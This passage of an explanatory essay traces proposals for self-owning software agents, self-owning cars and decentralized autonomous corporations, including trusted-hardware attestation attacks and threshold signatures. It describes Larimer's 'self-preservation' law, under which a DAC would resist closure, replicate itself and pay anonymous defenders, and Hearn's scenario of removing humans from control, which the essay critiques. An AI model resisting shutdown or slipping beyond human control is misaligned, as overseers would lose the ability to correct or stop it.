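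The protection covers little besides the wallet. Flicker suited only brief computations, because it paused the rest of the machine while it ran, so the website itself would have to run without that protection. The host could put his own bitcoin address on the page that Ruth sees, and her software could catch this only by checking the chip's statement for itself. The host also stores the encrypted books, and could supply last week's version to collect twice on one invoice, unless the chip keeps a counter that reveals old copies. If the machine breaks, the key is lost, since no other chip can unseal it. An agent on trusted hardware therefore could not move to another machine by copying its wallet, as Maxwell had planned, and would have to send its coins to a new address while the old machine still worked.

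According to the page, breaking the lock would require modifying a tamper-resistant chip, which should discourage fraud as long as the sums were not extremely large. Szabo had set the same condition for the till of a vending machine.

### Whether software alone can hide a key

On 18 August 2012 a user who signed as Amiller objected to the whole design. In *Talk:Agent*, Amiller (2012) argued that an agent's code must contain its private key and be able to sign payments with it, without the host being able to extract the key. Cryptographers call this program obfuscation, and Amiller wrote that it is "generally impossible". An agent could safely run on a trusted machine and rent storage or bandwidth from strangers, but not the execution of its own code. Amiller wanted the page rewritten or removed.

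StorJ as originally described is open to this objection, although Amiller thought it wasn't because it only rented storage. Maxwell's site installs running copies of itself, with wallets, on one hosting service after another, which is the case Amiller considered unsafe.

The impossibility result dates from 2001. The full version, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), proves that no tool can turn every program into a "virtual black box", however long the tool is allowed to run. A virtual black box does the same job as the original program, but someone who has its code can learn nothing more from it than they could by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs.

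The core of the proof is a pair of programs built around two long random numbers, a password and a secret. The vault program returns the secret if its input is the password, and zero otherwise. The checker program takes another program as input, runs it on the password and reports whether the secret comes out. Someone who can only send inputs to the vault will practically never guess the password, so the vault looks to them like a program that always returns zero. But anyone who has the vault's code can feed it to the checker and get a yes, even if the code is scrambled, because the scrambled vault still returns the secret when given the password. Barak and colleagues then combined the pair into a single program that no tool can obfuscate.

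They extended the argument to digital signatures, which a wallet relies on. They constructed signature schemes that are secure by the usual standards, but anyone who has a program that signs with the key can compute the key from it. Therefore, no tool can safely hide the key inside a program for every signature scheme.

But those schemes are contrived for the purpose, as Barak and colleagues acknowledged of their counterexamples in general. The theorem does not show that Bitcoin's own signature scheme gives its key away, and it does not rule out tools that hide less or that work only on some useful class of programs. Barak and colleagues proposed two weaker definitions of obfuscation to study. So Amiller was right that nobody could promise a general method, but the theorem does not settle the case of one particular wallet. This was of little practical help to an agent's designer in 2012,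 because no one had a method for Bitcoin keys that a careful person would have trusted with money.

Even if the wallet were perfectly scrambled, the host could copy the whole program, run it in private and show it false invoices until it signed a payment. The host would then receive the coins without learning the key.

The theorem covers software whose code the attacker holds in full, so it doesn't apply to the Bitcoin Wiki's chip. With the key sealed in the chip, the host has only an encrypted version of the code and needs the chip to decrypt it. Security then depends on whether the host can break the chip.

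### Trusted hardware since then

Later processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt a running program's memory, so a whole server can work in isolation for months, whereas Flicker could do so only in short bursts. Engineers call these protected areas trusted execution environments, or TEEs. Several blockchain networks came to depend on them, and often let strangers contribute machines.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published two attacks that a dishonest host is well placed to use. Both work by placing a device between the processor and the memory to record the data passing between them. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that one of them, TEE.fail, needs physical access to the computer, which is hard for an outsider to get but which the host already has.

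*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, reports that the earlier attack, WireTap, took under 45 minutes with equipment worth less than $1,000, and that TEE.fail, which extended the method to newer machines, took roughly 15 minutes for about the same money. Both attacks extract the key a machine uses to sign its attestations, which lets an attacker forge a statement that any program he chooses is running safely inside a genuine chip. The WireTap researchers used a forged statement to join the test version of the Secret Network blockchain and received the secret seed its encryption depends on.

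This would defeat the check a StorJ parent makes before sending a child its first coins. The host could run an ordinary program on an ordinary machine, present a forged attestation and keep the money. He would spend the $1,000 only once and could repeat the theft with every new agent. If a hundred agents each kept $50 on his server, no single wallet would justify buying the equipment, but together they would hold $5,000. The wiki's advice to keep sums modest assumed that a thief would have to break the protection again for each wallet.

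Intel and AMD both replied that their chips are not meant to resist physical attacks of this sort. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, no software update can repair the flaw, so it will last as long as the machines do. Every network that published a response either already controlled which operators could join or began to do so. The post's author works at Ritual, a company that is building a blockchain on this same hardware, and so has reason to judge it leniently. The author still answered no when asked whether one could trust a billion dollars to an open network of such machines, but expected that answer to change eventually.

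The proposed remedy is to add a signature from the company holding the machine, confirming that the chip is in a guarded data centre. Intel has published a standard for such signatures, though the tools to use it had not shipped when the post appeared. Hardware that would be safe in the hands of a hostile owner is still years away. Present-day AI agents that keep their keys in these chips have the same limits. An agent can be reasonably safe on a server in a large company's data centre, but it then relies on that company's guards and reputation, whereas StorJ was supposed to compare offers from any strangers with servers to rent.

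### A corporation for every copy

Maxwell also relied on the law to protect StorJ. Its users and investors are people with legal rights, and he pointed out that people who have been harmed can often sue. If a host stole an instance's wallet and Ruth lost her prepaid storage as a result, she could take the host to court even though the program could not. However, she would have lost perhaps a few cents, and she would have to identify the host.

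Maxwell also suggested that each instance could form a corporation to own its assets, because a program can order the paperwork through web forms. When an instance had a child, its corporation would set up and initially own a subsidiary for the child. Later the child's users would technically own the subsidiary, under a charter that gave them very little authority. Maxwell thought this would make the instance's autonomy "both a technical and legal reality".

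An adult StorJ would come close to passing the three tests of self-ownership. Nobody would collect its profits after the investor and the parent received their share, provided that the charter denied the users a dividend. It would pass the test of controlling its own keys only while its host was honest or its chip resisted tampering. The corporation would hold title to its property, but the users would own the corporation, and Maxwell did not explain what would stop them from going to court to change the charter.

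### The company called Storj

Shawn Wilkinson took the name StorJ for a real storage business. In 2014, Garzik added a note to his reprint saying that the new project was unrelated to Maxwell's design. But in *Storj Master Plan*, Wilkinson (2016) wrote that the company's name and vision did come from StorJ, which he remembered as a storage system run by "many trustless autonomous AIs". Maxwell had designed StorJ to work without such AI.

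The last working stage of Wilkinson's plan was to "remove the human" and automate everything. His test was whether the entire staff could travel to the Moon, out of reach of the internet, while the network continued to thrive. He claimed partial success because customers could already retrieve files while the company's servers were offline, if their applications included some extra code. He also wanted a smart fridge to be able to open an account and pay for storage without a person's help.

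The technical design in *Storj* (Wilkinson, Boshevski and colleagues, 2016) follows Maxwell in replacing trust with small payments and frequent checks. Its network is made up of "farmers", people who rent out spare disk space. A user's software encrypts a file and cuts it into pieces called shards. Before it sends a shard to a farmer, it picks a set of random numbers, combines each with the shard and computes a hash of each result. From time to time it sends the farmer one of those numbers. The farmer can return the right hash only if he still has the whole shard, and a right answer earns him a payment, often of less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. Because farmers may switch off their machines whenever they like, *Storj* recommends storing extra pieces with different farmers, for example 40 pieces of which any 20 can rebuild the file.

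This network largely avoids the host problem. The farmers' machines hold encrypted shards and Ruth keeps the key, so a dishonest farmer has nothing to steal. Wilkinson and colleagues call each participant's software "an autonomous agent", meaning that it can negotiate contracts, move data and pay others without much human help. But each program has an owner, who controls its wallet and keeps what it earns. The software does not reproduce or buy improvements to itself. A company with shareholders backs the network.

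Storj agreed in October 2025 to a takeover by Inveniam, a data company that paid mainly in its own stock (Winegar, 2025, *Storj joins Inveniam to accelerate innovation*). Nine months later, Storj filed for bankruptcy protection in West Virginia to deal with old debts. Winter (2026), in *Storj announces voluntary financial restructuring to resolve legacy liabilities*, said that the network would keep running in the meantime. Storj also hoped to offer holders of its digital tokens a share in the restructured business, but a court would have to approve any such plan (Winter, 2026, *An open letter to the Storj token community*).

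Maxwell's StorJ would have had no such respite, because its host would have deleted it when it couldn't pay the rent. It would also have changed its prices without asking anybody. At the Storj company, by contrast, a staff member told farmers on the forum after the filing that he was working on a proposal to cut their pay and had made a calculator to help find an acceptable range. One farmer replied that he would stop storing his more than 400 terabytes if there was any cut, and another offered to take over the data.

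## The self-owning car, 2013 to 2015

StorJ would have run on other people's servers, but Mike Hearn, a Google engineer who also worked on Bitcoin's software, applied the same idea to a machine with its own computer. He described a self-owning car at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013, a date recorded in *The Future of Money* (Duivestein, 2014). Hearn had left Google by the time he discussed the idea again in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* (2015). He offered the car as a thought experiment and was not trying to build one.

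### A ride to the station

Hearn assumed that most people would stop owning cars once driverless taxis were common. Suppose a passenger, Ruth, wants to get to the station. She opens an app that sends her location and destination to the TradeNet, an online marketplace that replaces taxi companies' dispatch software. Cars reply with prices, which depend on how far away they are, how much fuel they have and how good their programming is. One car bids $3.10 and another $3.40, but the cheaper one has failed to complete a tenth of its rides, so Ruth, or her phone on her behalf, picks the $3.40 car and pays into its bitcoin wallet.

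Sensors in the road also offer to sell the car a faster lane or a short cut. The price rises with demand, and Ruth can pay extra for either.

Hearn gave the car bitcoin because he expected banks to struggle with a car as a customer, at least at first. The car uses its wallet to pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance. It is not self-aware, and Hearn said he was not assuming "any kind of Skynet-style artificial intelligence". Hearn's car has no owner, unlike the one in Szabo's car loan, where the software protected the rights of an owner and a lender.

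### Upgrades, births and bankruptcies

The car uses some of its earnings to pay programmers, as StorJ would have, so that it does not become obsolete. It runs the new code on half its pick-ups and the old code on the rest, then decides whether to keep the upgrade. This is a good way to test a pricing rule. A car that gives 10,000 rides a year would have more than 400 rides under each version to compare after a month.

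Crashes are too rare for such a test. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 201 collisions, including even the slightest contact, over 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that rate, a car that drives 80,000 miles a year has a collision about every two years. If an upgrade doubled the risk, a single car could easily wear out before its own records showed the change. Cars could pool their results, but a company with thousands of cars already has results from its whole fleet.

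When there are too few cars, the existing ones pool their surplus and order another from a factory. The new car competes with the cars that bought it but gives them part of its profits until it has repaid what Hearn called a "birth loan". After that it is independent. Hearn also wanted the cars to keep their profits low, which would make them slow to multiply. If a new car cost $40,000 and each existing car made a profit of 10 cents a ride, or $1,000 a year, forty cars would need a year to buy one more.

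When there are too many cars, some switch themselves off in long-term parking and wait, while others drive to another city to look for work. A car should keep driving as long as the fare covers the costs it would save by parking. Suppose a ride costs $3.40 to provide. Of this, $2.00 goes on electricity, tyres and cleaning, which the car saves by parking, and $1.40 on insurance and ageing, which continue regardless. At a fare of $2.80, the car loses $0.60 by driving but would lose $1.40 by parking, so it should park only if the fare falls below $2.00.

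A car that runs out of money and fuel would "go bankrupt, effectively, and become available for salvage". Someone would then have to tow it away, whereas a hosting company can delete a bankrupt program at no cost. Whether the person who tows the car may keep the scrap depends on who holds legal title to the car.

### Removing the owner

Hearn thought rides would be cheaper if no company took a profit from them. Reason's *The Coming Robotic World*, an account of the 2013 talk, says that a driverless taxi service already saves the driver's wages and could save more by getting rid of "the capitalist". Hearn said the car would be "the most moral, socially minded capitalist possible" if its programmers let it keep only a small reserve for hard times.

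Hearn also thought a machine could be more honest than a company, though he conceded that some people would find it creepy to do business with one. A computer can prove to a third party what software it is running, so he argued that customers would have "no risk of it ripping you off". That claim is too strong, because the proof only identifies the program, and somebody still has to read it and find its flaws. The proof also depends on a tamper-resistant chip, and the 2025 attacks on such chips needed less time than an attacker would have alone with a car parked overnight.

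The first self-owning car would have no earlier car to pay for it, so Hearn proposed funding it through an assurance contract, in which supporters make pledges that nobody can collect unless the total reaches a target. He had written a program called Lighthouse for such contracts. *On Native Bitcoin Apps, Open Source Communities* (Hearn, 2015) describes it as all-or-nothing crowdfunding without a trusted third party.

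Suppose a manufacturer will deliver the first car for $40,000 in bitcoin. Each of 400 supporters signs a transaction that pays the manufacturer the full $40,000 but takes only $100 from that supporter's coins. Bitcoin lets a signature fix the payee and the amount while letting others add money. With 399 signatures, the transaction would pay out $40,000 from $39,900, so every node rejects it. The 400th signature makes it valid. Until then, the supporters keep their coins, and any of them can withdraw by spending the $100 elsewhere.

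This protects supporters from paying towards a car that nobody orders, but it gives them little reason to pledge. They receive no shares, and people who gave nothing can ride at the same fare. The pledges are essentially gifts, and they account for most of the saving in Hearn's scheme.

If a human owner bought the same car for $40,000 and added a 10 per cent margin to the $3.40 cost of a ride, the fare would be $3.74. His 34 cents a ride would come to $3,400 a year, a return of 8.5 per cent on the price of the car. If a self-owning car borrowed the $40,000 at 8 per cent instead, the first year's interest would be $3,200, or 32 cents a ride, and it would have to charge $3.72. Removing the owner would then save Ruth two cents a ride. The fare falls to $3.40 only if somebody provides the money without asking for a return. Likewise, the birth loan keeps fares low only if the parent cars charge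 little or no interest.

### Bailey's objection

David Bailey, a car industry expert at Aston Business School, told the BBC that he couldn't see it happening. He expected economies of scale in production and purchasing to persist, so that big groups operating fleets would outcompete individual self-owned cars.

Suppose supporters do give the money, so the self-owning car can charge $3.40. A company with thousands of cars provides the same ride for 15 per cent less, or $2.89. With a 10 per cent margin it charges about $3.18, which is 22 cents less than the self-owning car, and still makes a profit. In general, if scale cuts costs by a fraction $s$ and the company adds a margin $m$, the self-owning car is cheaper only when

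$$(1-s)(1+m) > 1.$$

With a 10 per cent margin, the result reverses if scale saves the company less than about 9 per cent. With a 15 per cent saving, the result reverses if the company's margin exceeds about 17.6 per cent. A company that had driven out its rivals might well charge enough to earn that margin. Self-owning cars could then return, though the company could cut its fares whenever they did.

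The cars already pool money to order new cars, so they could also get some of the savings by buying tyres and insurance together. If this gave them half the company's saving, a ride would cost them just under $3.15, slightly less than the company's fare. Miller and Drexler had expected small programs to form groups resembling firms, and self-owning cars would have a similar reason to do so.

Some economies of scale don't require a common owner. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles in California without a rider, so each mile with a passenger has to cover the cost of about 1.9 miles of driving. Reducing the empty share to 40 per cent would lower the cost of a passenger mile by about 13 per cent, which is nearly the whole saving in the example. A marketplace that included every car in the city could match cars with passengers as well as a single fleet could.

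The company has a clearer advantage in purchasing. The website Platform Aeronaut estimates the full cost of Waymo's older Jaguars at $175,000 to $500,000 each and that of its newer Ojai at roughly $75,000. Newer hardware probably explains much of the drop, but Waymo is also ordering the Ojai by the thousand. Waymo can also spread the cost of staff across its fleet. Its remote team helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per hundred rides, and a lone car would have to hire such help. Bailey's objection therefore seems right for a single car or a small group. It might not apply to a large alliance of self-owning cars, but such an alliance would first need the capital to grow.

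### Insurance, repairs and someone to sue

A self-owning car's program could pay for insurance, but only if an insurer agreed to cover a customer with no legal standing and to price the risk again after every software upgrade. Without insurance, a crash victim would have almost nothing to claim. A car that saved $1,000 a year would have $5,000 after five years, which would not pay for a serious injury. Reason concluded that property, contract and tort law would all need rethinking.

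Repairs make the car vulnerable to the mechanics it pays. A mechanic can charge for brake pads he never fitted, and he has hours alone with the chip that holds the car's private key. The car could pay a second garage to check the work, but that garage would have the same access to the chip.

Regulators also expect to deal with a company. TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) reports that before rides could begin in London, Transport for London issued permits for 15 cars with safety drivers to Wayve, the British firm that supplies the driving software. It also reports that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo could decide on that recall for its whole fleet, whereas each self-owning car would have to accept the repair separately. A car programmed to choose upgrades by their effect on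 its earnings might reject one that made it safer but slower.

### Ruled by machines

Hearn's reasons were political as well as economic. He told the BBC that technology, power and profit were becoming more centralised in every sector. Even when people designed decentralised technologies, he said, one or two big Silicon Valley start-ups became dominant through spending and then became entrenched. He called the autonomous agent "almost a reaction against the current trend".

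He went further at a conference that August. In *Fight for the right to be ruled by machines* (Hearn, 2015), he described how the next fifty years might go if politics gets steadily worse. In this scenario, some people decide that they can trust only computers to control cars, planes, mobile networks and legal systems, and that the humans in charge must be removed.

Companies would lose some power over an ownerless car, since no head office could raise its fares or order it to refuse a passenger. But programmers would still have to write its rules. Hearn said that "we can encode whatever rules we like". The first programmers would decide how much profit is excessive, and later ones could change that rule by selling the car an upgrade. Passengers would have no way to dismiss the programmers, though they could take their business elsewhere.

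Hearn did not expect his side to win. He thought Google, Uber and Lyft might come to dominate the roads, although a backlash could still prevent it.

### Who owns the robotaxis

Large companies dominate robotaxis in 2026, as Hearn predicted. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo has 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it recently borrowed. With the slim profits in the example above, 4,000 self-owning cars would add only 100 cars a year. Waymo buys its cars from manufacturers and mostly relies on partners to clean and maintain them, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility*. A self-owning car could in principle hire the same partners, so its greater difficulty is raising money.

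Uber comes closest to running a TradeNet. It has more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners, including Amazon's Zoox, whose cars now take Uber passengers in Las Vegas. But *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026) describes a strategy in which Uber controls booking, dispatch and payment, whereas Hearn wanted no company to control these. Uber has also begun to buy cars. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes deals for at least 20,000 vehicles from Lucid and 10,000 from Rivian, and expects Uber's data to help keep the vehicles in use. *Robotaxi in London* (Nachez, 2026) reports that Uber owns and operates the London fleet that Wayve's software drives.

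Tesla has started selling its Cybercab to private buyers, by invitation only. The buyer owns the car, but it won't move without a $299 monthly subscription, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). Muller (2026) adds in *Tesla's Cybercab* that owners may have little control over how they use it. Szabo's lock released the car for good after the last loan payment, whereas a Cybercab owner must keep paying for as long as they use the car. The Cybercab does separate control from ownership, but the manufacturer gets the control.

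No ownerless car appears to have carried a paying passenger. The closest projects gave a car a wallet but left people in charge of it. In 2017 the parts maker ZF, the bank UBS and the energy company innogy announced Car eWallet, which would let a car pay for tolls, parking and charging from money loaded in advance (CoinDesk, *Blockchain Wallets Are Coming (Maybe Soon) to a Car Near You*). A demonstration contract on HackerNoon pays a car's earnings to as many as 100 human owners.

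A project that set out to build Hearn's TradeNet also plans to bring back human investors. *The autonomous machine cloud*, a forum post from a group that has spent six years on the idea, reports working prototypes at an "embryo stage". People would buy tokens in each machine, vote on its prices and maintenance, and share its revenue. The prospect of a return would solve the problem of finding capital, but the car would once again have to earn a profit for its investors.

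## Proposals for companies without managers, 2013

Within weeks of Hearn's talk proposing taxis without shareholders, three other writers proposed companies that would have shareholders but no managers. They called such a company a decentralized (or sometimes "distributed") autonomous corporation, or DAC. Its business rules would run as software on many computers, and it could pay dividends.

The name became public in September 2013. Daniel Larimer, a programmer designing a blockchain called BitShares, used it on 7 September in an article about what Bitcoin pays for its security. His father Stan followed on 14 September with *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics* (Larimer, 2013), and Buterin began a series of articles on 19 September. Stan Larimer gives these dates in the preface to a later reprint, where he credits his son with the name, but Charles Hoskinson, who worked with the Larimers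 that summer, credits Stan with the idea in IOG's *Some History, Some Musings and My Take on the DAO*. According to the scholarly glossary entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, enthusiasts first used the term informally in forums and chats, so earlier examples may well exist. Buterin soon preferred a more general term, the decentralized autonomous organization, and explained why in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014).

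Buterin argued that for two hundred years machines had replaced manual workers but not managers. He asked whether automation could start with the managers instead. In a bakery, for example, a program would replace the directors and managers, while the baker and the shareholders would stay. The program would collect the revenue, pay the baker and the landlord, and send the rest to the shareholders. It would also have to find its own computers to run on.

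### Bitcoin as a company

The Larimers and Buterin all argued that Bitcoin was already such a company. Buterin, who credited Daniel Larimer with the observation, described the 21 million coins as shares and the miners as staff, one of whom received a wage of 25 new bitcoins about every ten minutes. In his account, the shareholders also do most of the marketing, since they gain when other people want to buy. Stan Larimer compared Bitcoin to an old-fashioned Swiss bank, which keeps private accounts and moves money between them when it receives a signed cheque.

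Viewed as a company, Bitcoin paid its staff, the miners, a lot. At 144 wages a day, it issued about 1.3 million new shares a year when some 11.7 million existed, diluting existing shareholders by about 11 per cent. At $114 a coin, a price from one of Buterin's examples, the staff earned roughly $150 million a year. People who think of bitcoin as money can easily overlook this cost because holders bear it through dilution instead of paying it directly.

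The comparison is weakest on the rights of shareholders. Unlike a share in the bakery, a bitcoin carries no claim on profits and no vote. Stan Larimer acknowledged that Bitcoin makes no profit, because all its revenue goes to the miners. The miners also have the votes, since the rules change only when most of them switch to new software. In *Decentralized Autonomous Jedi Mind Tricks*, Daniel Larimer and Charles Evans later described bitcoins as non-voting shares. They added that miners may sell their coins as soon as they receive them, so the people with the votes might have no lasting stake in the company.

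Larimer and Evans saw this as a reason to keep the metaphor, because it exposed a weakness that nobody notices in a currency. But the metaphor also suggests that Bitcoin has assets, as a bakery does. If a bakery fails, its shareholders can sell the oven, while Bitcoin's holders have nothing comparable to sell. Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin's software takes in almost no information about the world except the time, and can adjust nothing about itself except the difficulty of mining. The software essentially keeps Bitcoin's share register. Running a share register without managers is weak evidence that a bakery can run without them.

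### Three laws for a company

Stan Larimer wanted people to be able to trust a DAC more than a company run by humans. He took his method from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots may not harm people, must obey orders and must protect themselves, with the earlier duties overriding the later ones. Larimer gave DACs three laws of their own:

1. Integrity: "A DAC must always obey its own published business rules."
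2. Incorruptibility: a DAC must never change its rules without its stakeholders' consent, "except where such change would conflict with the First Law".
3. Self-preservation: a DAC must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the other two laws.

As in Bitcoin, the nodes would check one another's work and ignore any node that broke the rules. Anyone could inspect the software.

Unlike Asimov's robots, which put human safety first, Larimer's DACs put their own rules first. He admitted that a DAC could have an unbreakable intention "to rob you blind", as long as its code made this plain. He argued that people who dislike a DAC's rules can refuse to do business with it. This protects customers who can read the code or know somebody who can, but it doesn't protect outsiders. For example, a storage DAC might promise never to delete a file while somebody is paying for it. If a thief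 uploaded Ruth's medical records and paid for ten years, the DAC would violate its law of integrity by taking them down. Ruth couldn't protect herself by taking her business elsewhere, because she was never a customer.

Programmers can also write a rule that does something they did not intend. Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) observes that robotic corporations "take their bylaws literally". Its example is The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum that let members split off with their share of the money. An attacker found a way to restart the split before it had finished, collecting the same share repeatedly and taking more than $54 million. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, called this a legitimate use of a feature in the code. Larimer's law of integrity supports the letter's claim, because the software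 followed its published rules.

Larimer's law of incorruptibility also has a drafting error. He presumably meant that even the stakeholders' consent cannot justify breaking the published rules. As written, however, the exception allows changes without their consent exactly when those changes would break the rules, and a computer would apply it literally. Asimov's version makes sense because he attached the exception to a duty to obey orders.

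It is also unclear whose consent the law requires. Larimer referred to stakeholders, but then described a vote by more than half of the "work force", which in Bitcoin means the miners. He claimed that the three laws themselves could never change, but they would be part of the software, and a majority of the miners could install a version without them.

Because of the law of self-preservation, a DAC under Larimer's laws would have to resist closure unless its published rules allowed it, whereas shareholders or a court can close an ordinary company such as a bakery. Larimer didn't propose a rule for closing a DAC, such as a vote by two thirds of its shareholders. He recommended software that could spread copies of itself without its creators' help, and anonymous programmers whom the DAC would pay to defend it. He expected the market to eliminate bad DACs, since people would stop using a company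 that offered nothing of value. But the archive with Ruth's medical records would survive as long as the thief and others like him kept paying.

### Whether anyone could regulate them

Larimer wrote that DACs "don't need regulation, you don't want to regulate them, and happily you can't", but he was less sure elsewhere in the same essay. He called attacks on a DAC's creators its "Achilles heel", because governments could shut down their web addresses, serve them with injunctions or force them to install back doors. He also expected a never-ending arms race between developers and the people trying to corrupt their software. Since developers could lose that race, he could reasonably claim only that DACs would be hard to corrupt.

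Users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, argued over these ideas that October after one posted *Dawn of Autonomous Corporations, Powered by Bitcoin* (sidko, 2013). One critic wrote that every corporation ultimately traces back to a natural person, and that no government would recognise a program as legally independent. Another user replied that criminals already hide behind chains of shell companies and trusts. But a shell company hides its owner, while a DAC was supposed to have nobody in control, so the reply showed only that governments often fail to find the person responsible.

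A reader made the more practical objection that the law could keep digital currencies too small to matter. Even if a government cannot stop a DAC's nodes, it can forbid banks, shops and exchanges from dealing with it. Bitcoin's network could survive such a ban, but a bakery would probably fail because it needs flour, a shop lease and customers with ordinary money.

In December 2013 David Johnston, a developer of the Mastercoin project, proposed the name "distributed applications", partly to avoid words like "shares" that suggest regulated business. Daniel Larimer and Evans replied that regulators would take an interest whatever the name, comparing them to animal control officers, who would not leave a pack of pit bulls alone just because their owner called them canines. They wanted to keep the word "corporation" because it helped people design the systems.

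Project DISCO's *Competing with Skynet*, a sympathetic article from February 2014, praised DACs for their low starting cost and for published rules that protect against fraud. But it also raised questions about what protection from liability a DAC would have and whether society should let bad directors stay anonymous. The law normally limits the liability of a company's shareholders to the price of their shares, but people who bought shares in a DAC could not count on that protection.

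### A company that cannot keep a secret

Stan Larimer accepted that an open-source DAC cannot have a bitcoin wallet, because every node can read its code and data, leaving it "no place to keep a private key of its own". It cannot hold dollars or gold either, since somebody would have to look after them. Larimer concluded that a DAC works best when it deals in its own shares, which exist only on its blockchain.

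A company can pay people in its own shares without using a private key to sign the payment. Bitcoin pays miners in a similar way. Every node applies the rule that whoever completes a block may credit themselves with 25 coins, and rejects any block that claims more. A storage DAC could credit ten shares to anyone who proves that they still have a customer's file. It has no wallet to steal from, so the host problem largely disappears. However, its shares are worth only what somebody will pay for them. If a supplier insists on dollars, a shareholder or contractor must sell some shares and be trusted to pass on the money.

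In *The law of the free* (Larimer, 2013), a mailing-list exchange from 2 November, Daniel Larimer described a decentralized bank that would lend notes denominated in gold, corn or oil, with the bank's own shares as collateral. Benjamin Cordes had just objected on the list that announcing "I own 1 metric ton of gold" does not make it true. Larimer's notes avoid this objection because they promise the value of gold and not the metal. But the collateral can lose its value when holders most need it, because the share price is most likely to fall when people have lost confidence in the bank. If $80 of shares back a $40 note, a 60 per cent fall in the share price leaves $32. The bank also needs the price of gold, which its nodes cannot calculate.

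Buterin wanted the company to hold bitcoin and private data, so he needed a way for many computers to use a key that none of them could see. His simplest option was to give each of a thousand computers its own key and require 501 signatures for every payment. Those signatures, at about 70 bytes each, would take up 35 kilobytes. By default, Bitcoin's standard software refused any transaction with a script longer than 10,000 bytes, which left room for about 140 signatures. The method also worked only for money, because Bitcoin's network would check the signatures on a payment but could not keep other data secret.

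### Calculating with divided secrets

Buterin turned to secure multiparty computation, in which many computers jointly calculate with a secret that none of them sees whole. The method he described starts with secret sharing, which Szabo had suggested for keys with several owners. Suppose three computers are to hold the number 7, so that any two can recover it but one alone cannot. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line $y = 7 + 3x$. The computers receive the heights of the line at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and the line meets the vertical axis at 7. A single point lies on countless lines, so it does not reveal the secret. (Real systems keep only remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with one share.)

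For 501 computers out of 1,000, the dealer uses a curve with more random coefficients:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{500}x^{500}.$$

Here $s$ is the secret, and it takes 501 points to determine the curve. The company can still use its wallet if up to 499 computers fail.

The computers can also calculate with their shares. Here the same three computers hold a second secret, 5, shared along the line $y = 5 + 2x$:

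| | Secret | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Second number | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Sum | 12 | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| Product | 35 | 70 | 117 | 176 |

To add the secrets, each computer adds its own two shares. Any two of the results give a line that starts from 12, the correct sum, although nobody has seen the 7 or the 5. Multiplication is harder because the products of the shares lie on a curve, so two of them are not enough to find the answer. A line through 70 and 117 would start from 23, whereas the curve through all three points starts from 35, the correct product. The computers must therefore exchange messages after a multiplication to get back to shares on a line, which slows the method.

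Buterin noted that almost any calculation, including machine learning, can be reduced to steps like these. The program must be a fixed circuit without ordinary "if" statements, because choosing a branch would reveal information about the secret.

To create a wallet, he had each computer pick a random private key and publish the matching public key. The network would combine the public keys into one address that any 501 computers could spend from. His recipe leaves out the step that ensures every group of computers arrives at the same private key. If three computers pick 10, 4 and 9 at random, the line through the first two points starts from 16, but the line through the last two starts from −6, so the two pairs get different keys. In the usual method, each computer deals out shares of its random number, and every computer adds up the shares it receives. It then has a share of the total, 23,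 which serves as the private key. Adding the published public keys gives the public key for that total, so the network can work out its address without assembling the private key.

Buterin said that signing was "somewhat more complicated". The signature formula that Bitcoin used in 2013 is

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd),$$

where $d$ is the private key, $h$ is a number computed from the payment, $k$ is a fresh random secret and $r$ is a public number derived from $k$. The computers have to invert one shared secret and multiply the result by another. Since 2021, Bitcoin has also accepted Schnorr signatures, for which $s = k + ed$ with a public number $e$. Each computer can work out its share of that with no secret multiplication at all.

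Buterin estimated that the work grows with the cube of the number of computers, so ten computers would need about 1,000 steps and a thousand computers would need about a billion. A simple loop of a billion steps took about twenty seconds on his laptop, so he thought a thousand computers was roughly the practical limit. But if every multiplication in a program takes a billion steps, a program with a million multiplications would take about 230 days on the same laptop. Buterin expected the company to run only the core of its decision-making this way and to hire outside contractors for the harder thinking.

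### What has become practical since

Signing with a divided key is now practical. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) cites research on systems that major organisations already use, including three attacks on them. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) tested divided keys with a newer kind of signature that should withstand quantum computers. When any three of five computers could sign, a signature took 6 to 22 milliseconds depending on the method, compared with half a millisecond on one machine. With up to 32 signers, the slowest result in the main benchmark was 194 milliseconds. NIST, the US standards agency, is collecting such schemes under a call that Brandão and Peralta (2026) set out in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, and it scheduled 24 preview talks about them for that autumn. A company's wallet could therefore be safe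 from any single host, though 32 signers is far fewer than Buterin's thousand.

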